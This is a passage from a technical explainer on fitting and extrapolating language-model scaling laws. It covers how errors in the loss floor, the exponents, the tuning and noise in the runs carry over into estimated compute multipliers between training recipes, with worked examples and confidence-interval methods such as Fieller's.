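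The pattern can also change with the details of the test. On CommonsenseQA, one group's models improved irregularly and another's improved smoothly, although both groups had trained on some of the same text. Their set-ups differed in several ways, including the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group saw no trend only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

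An average score over many tasks is easier to extrapolate than a score on a single task. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), the source of the 46 tasks, proposes a law for the average score and lists predicting individual tasks among its limitations. However, a multiplier estimated from an average depends on which tasks are included.

### Formulas for loss curves

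Extrapolating loss also requires a formula. The common formulas often agree closely across the measured range but diverge beyond it, because each makes a different assumption.

| Form | Formula | Assumption beyond the data |
|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | L = A × C^(−α) | Loss keeps falling by the same percentage for every tenfold increase in compute, all the way to zero |
| Power law with a floor | L = E + A × C^(−α) | Reducible loss keeps the same exponent, and the estimate of E is right |
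| Chinchilla | L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β | The same for model size N and training tokens D separately, with new text always available |
| Broken power law | Several power laws joined by smooth bends | The curve has no further bends |
| Saturating | L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h) | The power laws inside h continue, and both E and L₀ are right |

The pure power law is appealing because it has only two parameters and is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Almost any loss curve looks straight on those axes over a short range, so a good fit there is weak evidence that the floor is zero.

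The Chinchilla form takes its name from a 2022 language model from DeepMind. It splits the reducible loss into a part due to the model's limited size and a part due to limited training text. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the form also implies a curve in compute. At the best split between size and text, moving a little compute from one to the other no longer helps, which happens when:

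α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The two parts therefore stay in a fixed ratio as compute grows, and both shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α + β)). If α and β are both 0.3, this is C^(−0.15). With an ideal split, the Chinchilla form reduces to a power law with a floor.

The longer form is still useful because it can draw on runs with a poor split and can predict what happens when text runs short. Davidson and colleagues quote a rule of thumb that a well-balanced run uses about 2 × √C tokens. By this rule, the 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText would run out at about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Past that point a developer has to repeat text or accept a poorer split, and a curve fitted to smaller runs will overestimate performance.

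Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, designed a saturating form for this situation. It counts the tokens a model sees, T, separately from the unique tokens available, D, and uses:

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

The terms stand for a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting, in which a large model memorises a small dataset and predicts new text worse. When h is small, the loss behaves much as in the Chinchilla form. When h is large, the loss levels off at L₀, the loss of a model that has learned nothing. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, L₀ is ln(50,257), or 10.82. In the Chinchilla form, the loss instead goes to infinity as the amount of data approaches zero.

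Broken power laws are the most flexible of the five. Bryant and Liu count three parameters in the usual version, plus three for each bend, so a curve with two bends has nine. Most scaling ladders have fewer than nine compute budgets. Even with enough runs, a researcher can only locate a bend if some of the runs used more compute than the point where it occurs.

To fit these forms, Bryant and Liu minimise the differences between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses, using a penalty that gives one bad run less influence than squared errors would. They start the search from many random points because a single search can settle on a poor solution. A power law with a floor can be fitted more easily by assuming a value for the floor, E. The logarithm of L − E is then linear in the logarithm of C, and ordinary regression gives the slope. Repeating this with different floors quickly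 shows how much the answer depends on the floor.

Each fit holds for only one recipe. Bryant and Liu stress that changing the architecture, the data mix, the optimizer or even the method of choosing settings can change all the fitted constants. To estimate a multiplier, a researcher therefore needs to fit a separate curve for each recipe being extrapolated, unless there are grounds to assume that the recipes share some of these constants.

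### Two curves through the same runs

An invented example shows how much two reasonable fits can differ. The true curve has a floor of 1.7, a reducible loss of 1.8 at 10¹⁷ FLOP and an exponent of 0.15. A researcher trains models at 10¹⁷, 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP and gets noiseless losses of 3.500, 2.974 and 2.602. The researcher wants to estimate how much compute the recipe needs to reach a loss of 2.2.

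A pure power law through the first and last runs has an exponent of 0.064. It predicts a loss of 3.018 for the middle run, which is too high by about 1.5%. A researcher could easily blame an error of that size on poor settings in one run. But the power law reaches a loss of 2.2 at about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, while the true curve reaches it at about 5.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

If this is the reference recipe and a candidate reached 2.2 with 10²⁰ FLOP, the true multiplier is 5.1, but the power law gives 1.4. If this is the candidate recipe instead, the power law gives a multiplier 3.8 times too high.

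Adding a floor to the formula helps only if the floor is about right. All the curves in this table pass exactly through the first and last runs.

| Assumed floor | Exponent | Predicted loss at 10¹⁸ FLOP | Compute to reach a loss of 2.2 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.064 | 3.018 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| 1.5 | 0.129 | 2.985 | 3.3 × 10²⁰ |
| 1.7 (true) | 0.150 | 2.974 | 5.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 1.9 | 0.179 | 2.960 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |

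The curves with floors of 1.5 and 1.9 differ by 0.025 at the middle run, which is less than 1% of the loss, but their compute predictions differ by a factor of 3.5.

A fit can give the wrong answer even when its floor is correct. A simple saturating curve with a floor of 1.7, an upper limit of 10.82 and a single power law for h also passes through both end runs, but it reaches a loss of 2.2 at 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a quarter less compute than the true value. Although the upper limit is far above every loss in the example, it bends the curve enough to change its slope at the low-loss end.

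### Why the floor is hard to pin down

The runs provide only total loss, so an error in the fitted floor can be offset by an error in the exponent. As the table shows, the exponent comes out larger when the floor is too high and smaller when it is too low. This is no longer possible once the reducible loss is small, because the curve then flattens visibly toward the floor. In the example, bringing the reducible loss down to 0.1 would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the budget of a very large training run.

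Laboratories with the largest budgets have the same problem. In November 2026 OpenAI listed an "unknown floor" among the drawbacks of perplexity as a measure of progress, because it doesn't know how much of its text is inherently unpredictable. Its models have reached a loss of about 0.76 on its main test set, drawn from its own code. The floor for that text must be between zero and that value, but OpenAI can infer little more from its runs.

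In 2026, Lourie and colleagues measured how much floor estimates vary by chance. They fitted the same kind of law to several independent samples, each with 128 runs on models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed well near the data, but their floors varied widely. Far enough beyond the data, the gap between two extrapolated curves depends mostly on their estimated floors, so Lourie and colleagues warn against simply picking the recipe with the lowest predicted loss.

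Lourie and colleagues ran into this when comparing two places to put a Transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. The original Transformer had them after each block ("post-norm"), while most later models have them before ("pre-norm"). They fitted curves to models with 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them on models with 134 million. When each design had its own floor, the fitted curves predicted that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm, at sizes beyond any they had tested, but pre-norm stayed ahead when both designs shared a floor. Both versions predicted the larger models about equally well, so they couldn't tell from the runs which was right. They favoured pre-norm because it did better at sizes near those tested and was much easier to tune.

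Sharing a floor makes sense if both recipes predict the same text and the floor is a property of that text. It also stops chance differences between two separately estimated floors from dominating the multiplier, though a shared floor can still be wrong. The assumption fails if something else limits how far one recipe's loss can fall. In Bryant and Liu's form, the loss of a recipe with a limited supply of text levels off above the true floor no matter how much compute it gets, at a level that depends on the amount of text. A researcher who gives that recipe the same floor as one with plenty of text will overestimate how far its loss can fall.

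Some researchers apply the same inversion to data instead of compute, and the floor enters in the same way. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, wanted to know how much a small supply of web text gains from machine-written rephrasings. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. Adding 32 rephrasings of every document lowered its loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41. To turn this into a multiplier, they used a law that predicts the loss of a standard recipe trained on D tokens with unlimited compute:

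L = 1.30/D^0.23 + 1.89

Solving for D at both losses and dividing one result by the other cancels the 1.30:

((3.55 − 1.89)/(3.41 − 1.89))^(1/0.23) ≈ 1.47

Kim and colleagues report 1.48, and the difference comes from rounding in the two losses. That figure means the standard recipe would need about 1.48 times as much web text to do equally well. Their best method, which inserts machine-written explanations into each document, reaches 1.80.

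As Kim and colleagues note, only the exponent and the floor affect this calculation. With a floor of 1.5 and the same exponent, the first multiplier would be 1.36 instead of 1.47. The large shift in the floor changes the multiplier only mildly because the two losses are close together and far above the floor. Kim and colleagues expect other reference laws from the same earlier work to give similar results, since all of them have similar exponents and floors.

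Kotha and Liang avoided most of the problem. They trained models with their reference recipe on several amounts of data, fitted a curve to the losses, and inverted it only at losses between those of actual runs.

### Tuning

All these fits treat each point as the lowest loss a recipe can reach with that much compute. In practice, each point is the lowest loss that someone found, which can be higher because poorly chosen hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) raise the loss.

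Lourie and colleagues tested how much tuning a scaling law needs. They trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters using many random combinations of settings, kept the best results and fitted a law to them. They checked the law on larger models, up to 268 million parameters. With 4 combinations per size, they found no scaling law, and with 16 the points were still too scattered for a reliable fit. With 64, the law was clearly visible but extrapolated poorly. It was accurate only with 256. Other choices mattered far less to whether a law appeared. Different ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws, and lowering the learning rate toward the end of training made the predictions much more precise but wasn't needed to see a law.

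Small models need so many attempts because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With four attempts, all four would miss this range about 72% of the time for the smaller model and 27% for the larger. If a token averages four characters, 0.1 bits per character is about 0.28 nats per token. That is much larger than the 0.01 error in the middle run of the invented example, which was enough to confuse a floor of 1.5 with one of 1.7.

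More attempts also help small models less. Lourie and colleagues expect the tuning error to shrink in proportion to M^(−2/γ), where M is the number of random attempts (not the multiplier) and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, the number of independent directions in the settings that really affect the loss near its best value. In large models γ falls to about 1, so doubling the attempts cuts the error by 75%, compared with about 30% when γ is 4.

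Weak tuning tends to raise the small-compute end of a curve more than the large-compute end. This makes the curve steeper than it would be with good tuning, so extrapolating it overestimates the recipe's performance at large scale.

If both recipes were badly tuned to the same degree, much of the error would cancel. Uneven tuning makes one recipe look better than it is, and the bias can go in either direction. If two identical recipes both follow the true curve from the example, the right multiplier is 1. But if the reference recipe's run at 10¹⁹ FLOP is poorly tuned and its loss is 0.02 too high, the candidate matches it with only 8.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and appears to have a multiplier of 1.16. If instead the reference recipe's large run is well tuned but its run at 10¹⁷ FLOP has a loss 0.05 too high, a curve through these two runs, with the correct floor, is too steep. It reaches a loss of 2.2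 at 4.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP instead of 5.1 × 10²⁰, so the candidate appears to have a multiplier of 0.86.

A single setting can have a much larger effect than this. Kotha and Liang tried different lengths for the final phase of training, in which the learning rate falls to zero. For mathematics text, limiting this phase to the last tenth of training made their recipe 28 times more data-efficient than spreading it over the whole run. A comparison that used the good schedule for one recipe and the bad one for the other would have mostly measured the effect of the schedule. The risk of such uneven tuning is greatest when a recipe is new, because the people proposing it have more reason to search for its best settings than for the old recipe's.

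Giving both recipes the same number of attempts doesn't solve the problem, because some recipes are harder to tune. Lourie and colleagues tried about 512 combinations for post-norm at each of the two smaller sizes and 128 for pre-norm. Pre-norm still gave the cleaner scaling law, and they thought more tuning could improve post-norm's.

They suggest checking whether each search has got close to the best settings. Near those settings, the loss surface is shaped like a bowl with some noise, so the best losses from a random search should follow a predictable distribution. If they don't, the search probably hasn't got close enough yet. For post-norm, only the very best results followed the distribution, an early sign that the design was hard to tune.

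All this takes relatively little compute at small model sizes. If training text grows in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million. Trying 256 combinations at each of the four sizes that Lourie and colleagues used for fitting would take about a third as much compute as the billion-parameter run.

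## How an error in the curve becomes an error in the multiplier

Loss falls so slowly with compute that a small error in a fitted curve can become a large error in the compute estimated from it. Errors in either recipe's curve carry over to the multiplier, unless they affect both curves alike and cancel.

### Errors in the loss

Solving the scaling law for the logarithm of compute gives:

ln C = (ln A − ln(L − E)) / α

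If the fitted curve is too high by a small amount δL near the target loss, the estimate of ln C is too high by about:

δ(ln C) = δL / (α × (L − E))

The error in log compute is the relative error in reducible loss divided by the scaling exponent. Suppose the target loss is 2.2, the floor is 1.7 and the exponent is 0.154. A 2% error in loss is 0.044, which is 8.8% of the reducible loss of 0.5. Dividing 0.088 by 0.154 gives 0.57, so the compute estimate is wrong by a factor of e^0.57, or about 1.8. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues found for a modern Transformer, the factor would be 2.6.

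*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) expresses the same sensitivity in terms of halving the reducible loss, which takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, or 90 times for an exponent α of 0.154. Estimating the compute to within 10% in this example would require a curve accurate to about 0.007 in loss.

### Errors in the slope

The effect of a slope error depends on how far the curve is extended. Suppose the fitted curve has the right floor, and the right reducible loss R₀ at some compute C₀ inside the measured range, but the wrong exponent. If the target's reducible loss is R*, the curve reaches it at a distance of:

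log₁₀(C*/C₀) = log₁₀(R₀/R*) / α

An exponent that is 10% too large makes this distance about 10% too short. Over two orders of magnitude, the estimate is off by 0.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.6. Over five, it is off by 0.5, or a factor of about 3.2. For a given percentage error and distance, this factor is the same whatever the size of the exponent.

This calculation assumes that the curve matches the data within the observed range, but rounding its constants too coarsely can make it miss. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the Chinchilla law to data reconstructed from the original paper's plots and found that rounding in the published constants had substantially biased the law's predictions.

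In the one-variable law, L = E + A × C^(−α), A is the reducible loss at a compute of 1 FLOP, many orders of magnitude below any real run. Even a small change in α, if A stays the same, therefore moves the curve a lot at the scale of real runs. Rounding α from 0.154 to 0.15 turns a compute estimate of 10²¹ FLOP into 3.6 × 10²¹. Chen and colleagues largely avoid this problem by dividing C by a base amount of compute. With a base of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the same rounding changes the estimate by only 13%.

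### Errors in the floor

Raising the floor has the same effect on L − E as lowering the target loss by the same amount. If A and α stayed fixed, a floor error would therefore matter as much as an equal error in loss. But as the previous section showed, a fit with a higher floor also has a larger exponent, which offsets part of the error.

For a curve that passes through two runs, both effects can be written down. Let R₁ and R₂ be the reducible losses of the smaller and larger run, and C₂ the larger run's compute. A small floor error δE then changes the estimate by about:

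δ(ln C*) = (δE/α) × (1/R* − 1/R₂) − δE × ln(C*/C₂) × (1/R₂ − 1/R₁) / ln(R₁/R₂)

The first term is the direct effect of the floor, and the second is the offset from the steeper slope. As the target approaches the floor, R* approaches zero and the first term grows in proportion to 1/R*. The second term grows only with the logarithm of compute, so it offsets a shrinking share of the first.

The table uses the invented curve from the previous section, which has a floor of 1.7 and an exponent of 0.15. All three fits pass exactly through the runs at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP.

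| Target loss | Compute with floor 1.6 (FLOP) | Compute with floor 1.7 (true) | Compute with floor 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | 5.1 × 10²⁰ | 7.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 2.0 | 7.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²² | 5.0 × 10²² |
| 1.9 | 5.9 × 10²² | 2.3 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 1.8 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | Never reached |

The answers from the two wrong floors differ by a factor of 1.8 at a loss of 2.2, and by a factor of about 60 at a loss of 1.9.

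### Noise in the runs

If the floor is known, fitting the curve is an ordinary straight-line regression of log reducible loss on log compute. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of compute and σ the standard deviation of the noise in one run's log reducible loss. The variance of the fitted line at x₀ is:

Var = σ² × (1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / S_xx)

Here n is the number of runs, x̄ is the average of their x values, and S_xx is the sum of their squared distances from x̄. The first term comes from uncertainty in the line's height at the centre of the data. The second comes from uncertainty in its slope and grows with distance from the centre.

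Patel and Han used five budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP in steps of half an order of magnitude, so the centre is at 10¹⁸ FLOP and S_xx is 2.5. The last column below assumes 1% noise in reducible loss and an exponent of 0.15.

| Compute (FLOP) | Standard error, as a multiple of one run's noise | 95% interval for compute: divide or multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.77 | 1.18 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.34 | 1.33 |
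| 10²¹ | 1.95 | 1.51 |
| 10²⁵ | 4.45 | 2.6 |

These intervals extend 3.18 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96, because five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise.

In an appendix, Lourie and colleagues write the same prediction as a weighted sum of the measured log losses, which makes it easy to see what one bad run does. The weight of run j is:

h_j = 1/n + (x₀ − x̄) × (x_j − x̄) / S_xx

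An error in that run shifts the prediction by h_j times the error. For the five budgets, the weights are:

| Run (FLOP) | Weight in the prediction at 10²¹ | Weight in the prediction at 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | −1.0 | −2.6 |
| 3.16 × 10¹⁷ | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3.16 × 10¹⁸ | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.4 | 3.0 |

If the largest run's reducible loss is 2% too high, the extended curve is 2.8% too high at 10²¹ FLOP and 6% too high at 10²⁵. With an exponent of 0.15, the compute estimates are then too high by factors of 1.2 and 1.5. The same error in the smallest run tilts the line the other way and makes the estimate at 10²⁵ FLOP about 30% too low, while in the middle run it has little effect.

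Poor tuning, which mostly affects small models, is worse than ordinary noise because it only raises the loss. Suppose it adds 4% to the reducible loss of the smallest run, 3% to the next, and so on down to nothing for the largest. The weighted errors add up to −12% at 10²⁵ FLOP, so the fitted curve reaches the true loss for that scale at less than half the true compute.

Lourie and colleagues use the weights to plan how much to tune each model size. In their example, with four sizes and a prediction one step beyond the largest, the weights from smallest to largest are −½, 0, ½ and 1. They would give the largest size the most compute but only a few runs, the smallest size many runs that each use little compute, and the second-smallest size hardly any runs. They have not yet tried this plan.

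The variance formula also shows how much extra runs help. Adding one run at 10²⁰ FLOP to the five budgets cuts the standard error at 10²⁵ FLOP from 4.45 to 2.79 times the noise. Training the original five-run ladder three times instead of once would cut it to 2.57 times the noise, with less than a third as much extra compute. However, repeating the ladder can't reveal a bend in the curve above 10¹⁹ FLOP.

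### What cancels between two curves

The log of the multiplier is the difference between two log compute estimates, so its variance is:

Var(ln M) = Var(ln C_ref) + Var(ln C_cand) − 2 × Cov(ln C_ref, ln C_cand)

The covariance is large if the same errors affect both curves. When both recipes are trained and scored on the same text, quirks of that text tend to move both losses in the same direction. If a researcher overestimates every run's compute by 20%, the error cancels in the multiplier.

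Using the same floor for both curves also removes much of the error that a wrong floor adds to the multiplier. Suppose a candidate's true multiplier over the reference recipe in the floor table is 1.5 at every scale, and both recipes have runs at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. If the researcher extends both curves to a loss of 1.9 with a floor of 1.8 instead of the correct 1.7, both compute estimates are about 15 times too high, but the estimated multiplier only rises from 1.5 to 1.63. It would be 23 if only the reference curve had the wrong floor, and 0.11 if only the candidate's did.

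Counting errors cancel less well if they add a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) considers the effect of wrongly including or excluding a constant number of parameters, such as those in the table that turns tokens into numbers. The error is a larger share of a small model's parameter count, so it changes the fitted exponent. For example, if 50 million extra parameters are counted, models with 50 and 500 million parameters are recorded as having 100 and 550 million. The same fall in loss then seems to need only 5.5 times as many parameters instead of 10 times as many, and the exponent for model size comes out about 35% too large. If the two recipes need different corrections, their slope errors won't cancel.

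Tuning errors often don't cancel either. One of Chen and colleagues' candidates adds a normalization step between groups of layers and feeds in the output of an earlier group. With its own tuning, its multiplier over a standard Transformer rose from 1.12 at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 1.25 at 10²⁰. When it used the standard Transformer's settings instead, its loss was 0.0078 higher at one model size, and the improvement in its scaling exponent disappeared. The shared settings made the comparison less fair because they suited only the standard Transformer.

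Slope errors are the most damaging kind in a long extrapolation. Chen and colleagues' estimated multiplier for their growing model rises from 1.6 at 10²⁰ FLOP to 2.7 at 10²⁵, which implies that the two exponents differ by about 5%. A 1% error in either exponent would change the multiplier by about 12% over those five orders of magnitude. On their main dataset, they report a standard error below 0.001 for every fitted exponent, which would be less than 1% of an exponent of 0.1. These standard errors treat the shared floor as known.

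If both curves have to be extended and their slope errors are independent, the variances add. Two errors that would each change the multiplier by a factor of 1.6 combine to a factor of about 1.9. If only the reference curve has to be extended, the candidate contributes little error, but no second slope error could offset the first.

### Lopsided intervals

Overestimating the loss and underestimating it by the same amount produce errors of different sizes in the multiplier. In the previous section's example, a candidate reached a loss of 2.2 with 10²⁰ FLOP, and the true multiplier was 5.1. If the reference curve is 0.1 too high near the target, it reaches 2.2 only where the true loss is 2.1, and the estimated multiplier is 23. If the curve is 0.1 too low, the estimate is 1.5. The first estimate is about 18 too high, and the second is less than 4 too low.

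Most of the asymmetry in the multiplier's error comes from converting a logarithm back into a ratio. For a multiplier of 5, an error of a factor of 4 each way gives a range from 1.25 to 20, which extends much further above 5 than below it. The floor adds to the asymmetry because the curve is flatter near it, so the errors are unequal even as factors, at 4.4 upward and 3.4 downward. Averaging several multipliers directly gives too much influence to the largest, so it is better to average their logarithms or report the median.

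### When the interval has no upper end

Finding the compute at which a fitted line reaches a given value is known in statistics as inverse prediction. The standard estimate, which Greenwell and Schubert Kabban (2014), in *investr*, trace to Eisenhart's *The Interpretation of Certain Regression Methods and Their Use* (1939), comes from solving the line's equation for x:

x̂₀ = (y₀ − a) / b

Here y₀ is the target value, a is the fitted intercept and b is the fitted slope. As Franz (2007) points out in *Ratios*, x₀ is a ratio of two noisy estimates. If the data allow a slope close to zero, they also allow an arbitrarily large x₀.

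The statistician E. C. Fieller worked out exact confidence limits for such ratios in papers from 1932 to 1954. Applied to a fitted line, his method tests every possible x₀ and keeps those where the line's height is close enough to the target, given its standard error:

|a + b × x₀ − y₀| ≤ t × σ × √(1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / S_xx)

Here σ is the noise estimated from the fit, and t is the number of standard errors for the chosen confidence level, 3.18 for 95% with five runs. On a graph, this amounts to drawing a confidence band around the fitted line and finding where a horizontal line at the target enters and leaves it. The US standards agency NIST describes a closely related calculation for calibrating instruments. Greenwell and Schubert Kabban give the solution as a formula:

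x̂₀ + [(x̂₀ − x̄) × g ± (t × σ/|b|) × √((x̂₀ − x̄)² / S_xx + (1 − g)/n)] / (1 − g), where g = t² × σ² / (b² × S_xx)

The number g measures how poorly the runs determine the slope. If g is below 1, the slope is significantly different from zero and the interval is finite. If g is above 1, one edge of the confidence band never reaches the target.

A common shortcut, the delta method, sets g to zero. Its interval is always finite and symmetric in x, but it can be badly wrong if the slope is uncertain. Suppose a benchmark score rises by four points for every tenfold increase in compute, and a line fitted to the reference recipe's scores at the five budgets reaches the target at 10²⁰ FLOP. If a candidate reached the target with 10¹⁹ FLOP, the multiplier is 10. The table gives 95% intervals for three noise levels, treating the target score as exact.

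| Noise in one score | Delta method | Fieller's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 points | 1.4 to 71 | 2.4 to 250 |
| 1.6 points | 0.2 to 510 | 1.0 to 2 billion |
| 2.0 points | 0.07 to 1,400 | Above 0.7, with no upper end |

With noise of 2 points, g is 1.01. Fieller's method then also accepts some implausibly small amounts of compute, which correspond to lines that slope downward. We can ignore these amounts if more compute never lowers the score.

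If the candidate's score comes from a noisy run, the exact formula has an extra term, 1/m, added to 1/n, where m is the number of runs behind that score. The extra term matters most when the extrapolation is short. For the five-run loss ladder above, with one candidate run and the same noise in both recipes, it raises the standard error from 0.77 to 1.26 times the noise at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but only from 4.45 to 4.56 times at 10²⁵.

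Von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, explain Fieller's results geometrically. They plot the denominator on the horizontal axis and the numerator on the vertical axis, so a ratio is the slope of a line from the origin. An ellipse represents the uncertainty in the two estimates, and the confidence set contains the slope of every line from the origin that meets the ellipse. If the ellipse doesn't touch the vertical axis, where the denominator is zero, the slopes form an ordinary interval. If it crosses that axis but doesn't contain the origin, the set includes arbitrarily large positive and negative ratios and excludes only a finite interval. If it contains the origin, the set includes every ratio.

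No method can rule out infinite intervals and still guarantee its stated confidence. In *The Nonexistence of 100(1-α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter*, Gleser and Hwang (1987) proved that in inverse regression no confidence interval can have both positive confidence and finite expected length. Franz explains that, in practice, a method that always gives finite limits can fall short of its stated confidence by any amount. This applies to the delta method and the standard bootstrap. Reporting a ratio only when Fieller's interval is finite has the same problem, so researchers who publish only multipliers with finite intervals may be overstating their confidence.

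Loss curves with a known floor rarely have this problem. In the five-run example with 1% noise, g is about 0.003, and the noise would have to reach 17% before g passed 1. An unknown floor can also remove the upper end, because if a floor at or above the target loss fits the runs acceptably, we can't rule out that the recipe never reaches that loss. The multiplier then has no upper limit if this is the reference recipe, and could be as low as zero if it is the candidate.

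### Random and systematic error

All these intervals cover random error, the variation you would see if you repeated the runs. The straight-line formulas also assume that the floor is known and that reducible loss follows a power law. Zhao and Ren state the same conditions for their forecast band, and note that estimating the floor adds uncertainty.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show how large this extra uncertainty can be. They fitted the Chinchilla form to four published scaling ladders with the usual search from many starting points, then looked for other parameter values that fitted the runs at least as well. With the curves extended to 300 times the largest training compute, the fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

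Some of that spread arose because the usual search stopped with a fitting error 2% to 180% above the minimum. Better optimization doesn't remove the problem, though, because two fits to an artificial ladder still differed by a factor of 75 when both were within 1% of the minimum. The usual test for least-squares fits with normal noise would need nearly 400 runs to reject a value of one parameter that raised the squared error by only 1%.

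Mlodozeniec and Frei propose reporting the full range of predictions from all near-best fits. Their algorithm divides the possible parameter values into boxes, calculates a lower bound on the fitting error in each box, and discards boxes that can't contain a near-best fit. This gives guaranteed limits on what the remaining fits predict at any scale. These limits are not a confidence interval, because the researcher chooses how close to the minimum error a fit must be to count as near-best.

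Even intervals meant to cover only random error can be much too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that confidence intervals as narrow as those published with the Chinchilla law would have required more than 600,000 experiments, but the Chinchilla researchers had probably run fewer than 500. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, the intervals were about 35 times too narrow.

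Repeating every run many times doesn't remove systematic error, such as consistently poor tuning, miscounted parameters or a formula with the wrong shape. Suppose a researcher fits the previous section's pure power law, which has the wrong shape, to five noiseless runs from that section's true curve, at budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The regression treats the small misfit as noise and estimates that a loss of 2.2 takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, with a 95% interval from 0.7 × 10²⁰ to 2.2 × 10²⁰. The true value is 5.1 × 10²⁰. Doing each run four times would narrow the interval to between about 1.1 × 10²⁰ and 1.4 × 10²⁰ but would not change the estimate.

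## Multipliers that grow or shrink with compute

Developers measure most multipliers on small models and then apply them to large ones, so their estimates can be wrong when a multiplier changes with scale. A small difference between two recipes' scaling exponents can change the multiplier several-fold over a long extrapolation.

### The formula

If both recipes have the same loss floor, the earlier formula for the multiplier follows from setting their reducible losses equal:

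A_ref × C_ref^(−α_ref) = A_cand × C_cand^(−α_cand)

Solving this for C_cand and dividing C_ref by the result gives:

M = (A_ref / A_cand)^(1/α_cand) × C_ref^(1 − α_ref/α_cand)

To carry a known multiplier from one amount of reference compute to another, only the ratio of the exponents matters:

M(C₂) = M(C₁) × (C₂/C₁)^(1 − α_ref/α_cand)

Over five orders of magnitude of compute, the multiplier grows by a factor of 2.8 if the candidate's exponent is 10% larger than the reference's, and falls to 0.28 of its starting value if the exponent is 10% smaller. If the floors differ, the multiplier isn't a power of compute, and it tends to infinity or to zero as the loss approaches the higher floor.

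Small experiments often can't show whether a multiplier grows or shrinks with compute. Suppose a candidate has a multiplier of 1.2 at 10¹⁷ FLOP and 1.3 at 10¹⁹. Extending this trend to 10²⁴ FLOP gives 1.6. But if each measurement could be wrong by 5%, the result could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.1. At the low end of that range, the multiplier shrinks slightly as compute grows.

### LSTMs and Transformers

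The largest published claim of a scale-dependent gain is for the move from LSTMs to Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues trained single-layer LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and modern Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, all on the same web text with 40 tokens per parameter. They gave each design the same resources for tuning the learning rate. They subtracted a floor of 1.9 from every loss and fitted a power law to the best results at 10¹⁶ FLOP and above.

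The exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. The gaps of 7.9 and 29 times mentioned earlier come from the fitted lines, at reducible losses of 3.4 and 2.5. Using individual training curves instead lowers the 7.9 to 5.9, so the fit affects the estimate even without a long extrapolation.

Other improvements showed no such trend. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" by undoing four changes that developers had made since 2017, such as newer ways of normalizing the numbers inside the network and tracking token order. Its curve was nearly parallel to the modern Transformer's, as was the curve of a Transformer trained with SGD, a simpler optimizer than AdamW, although the SGD runs were less stable. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying all the separately measured gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, gives 21.7, but the measured combined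 gain was 7.9.

To estimate the gain for frontier models of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves by about five orders of magnitude, to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. They put the total gain over the LSTM at 3,360. This is the product of a factor of 352 from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers, 3.7 from a better split between model size and training text, and about 2.6 from improvements that don't depend on scale. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes, which do depend on scale, make up 88% of the total, and the total makes up much of the 22,000-fold gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated from historical models.

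The total depends heavily on the 0.026 gap between the two exponents. Gundlach and colleagues tested what happens if that gap is 25% larger or smaller:

| How the exponent gap changes | Total gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| Curve anchored at 10¹⁶ FLOP | 485 to 35,860 |
| Curve not anchored | 17 to 2.16 million |

Changing only the LSTM's exponent by ±0.0065 gives nearly the same ranges. In the anchored version, the LSTM's line tilts around its value at 10¹⁶ FLOP, so it stays close to the runs. In the other version, the coefficient A stays fixed, so the line misses the runs badly, as in the earlier example of a rounded exponent. The anchored range, which still spans a factor of 74, is therefore more realistic.

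The fits suggest much less uncertainty, with intervals of at most 0.001 for the exponents. An error of that size in the LSTM's exponent would change the total by a factor of only about 1.4. But these intervals leave out any error in the floor or the tuning. They probably also understate random error, because many of the fitted points lie on the same training curves, where neighbouring points share whatever was unusual about that run.

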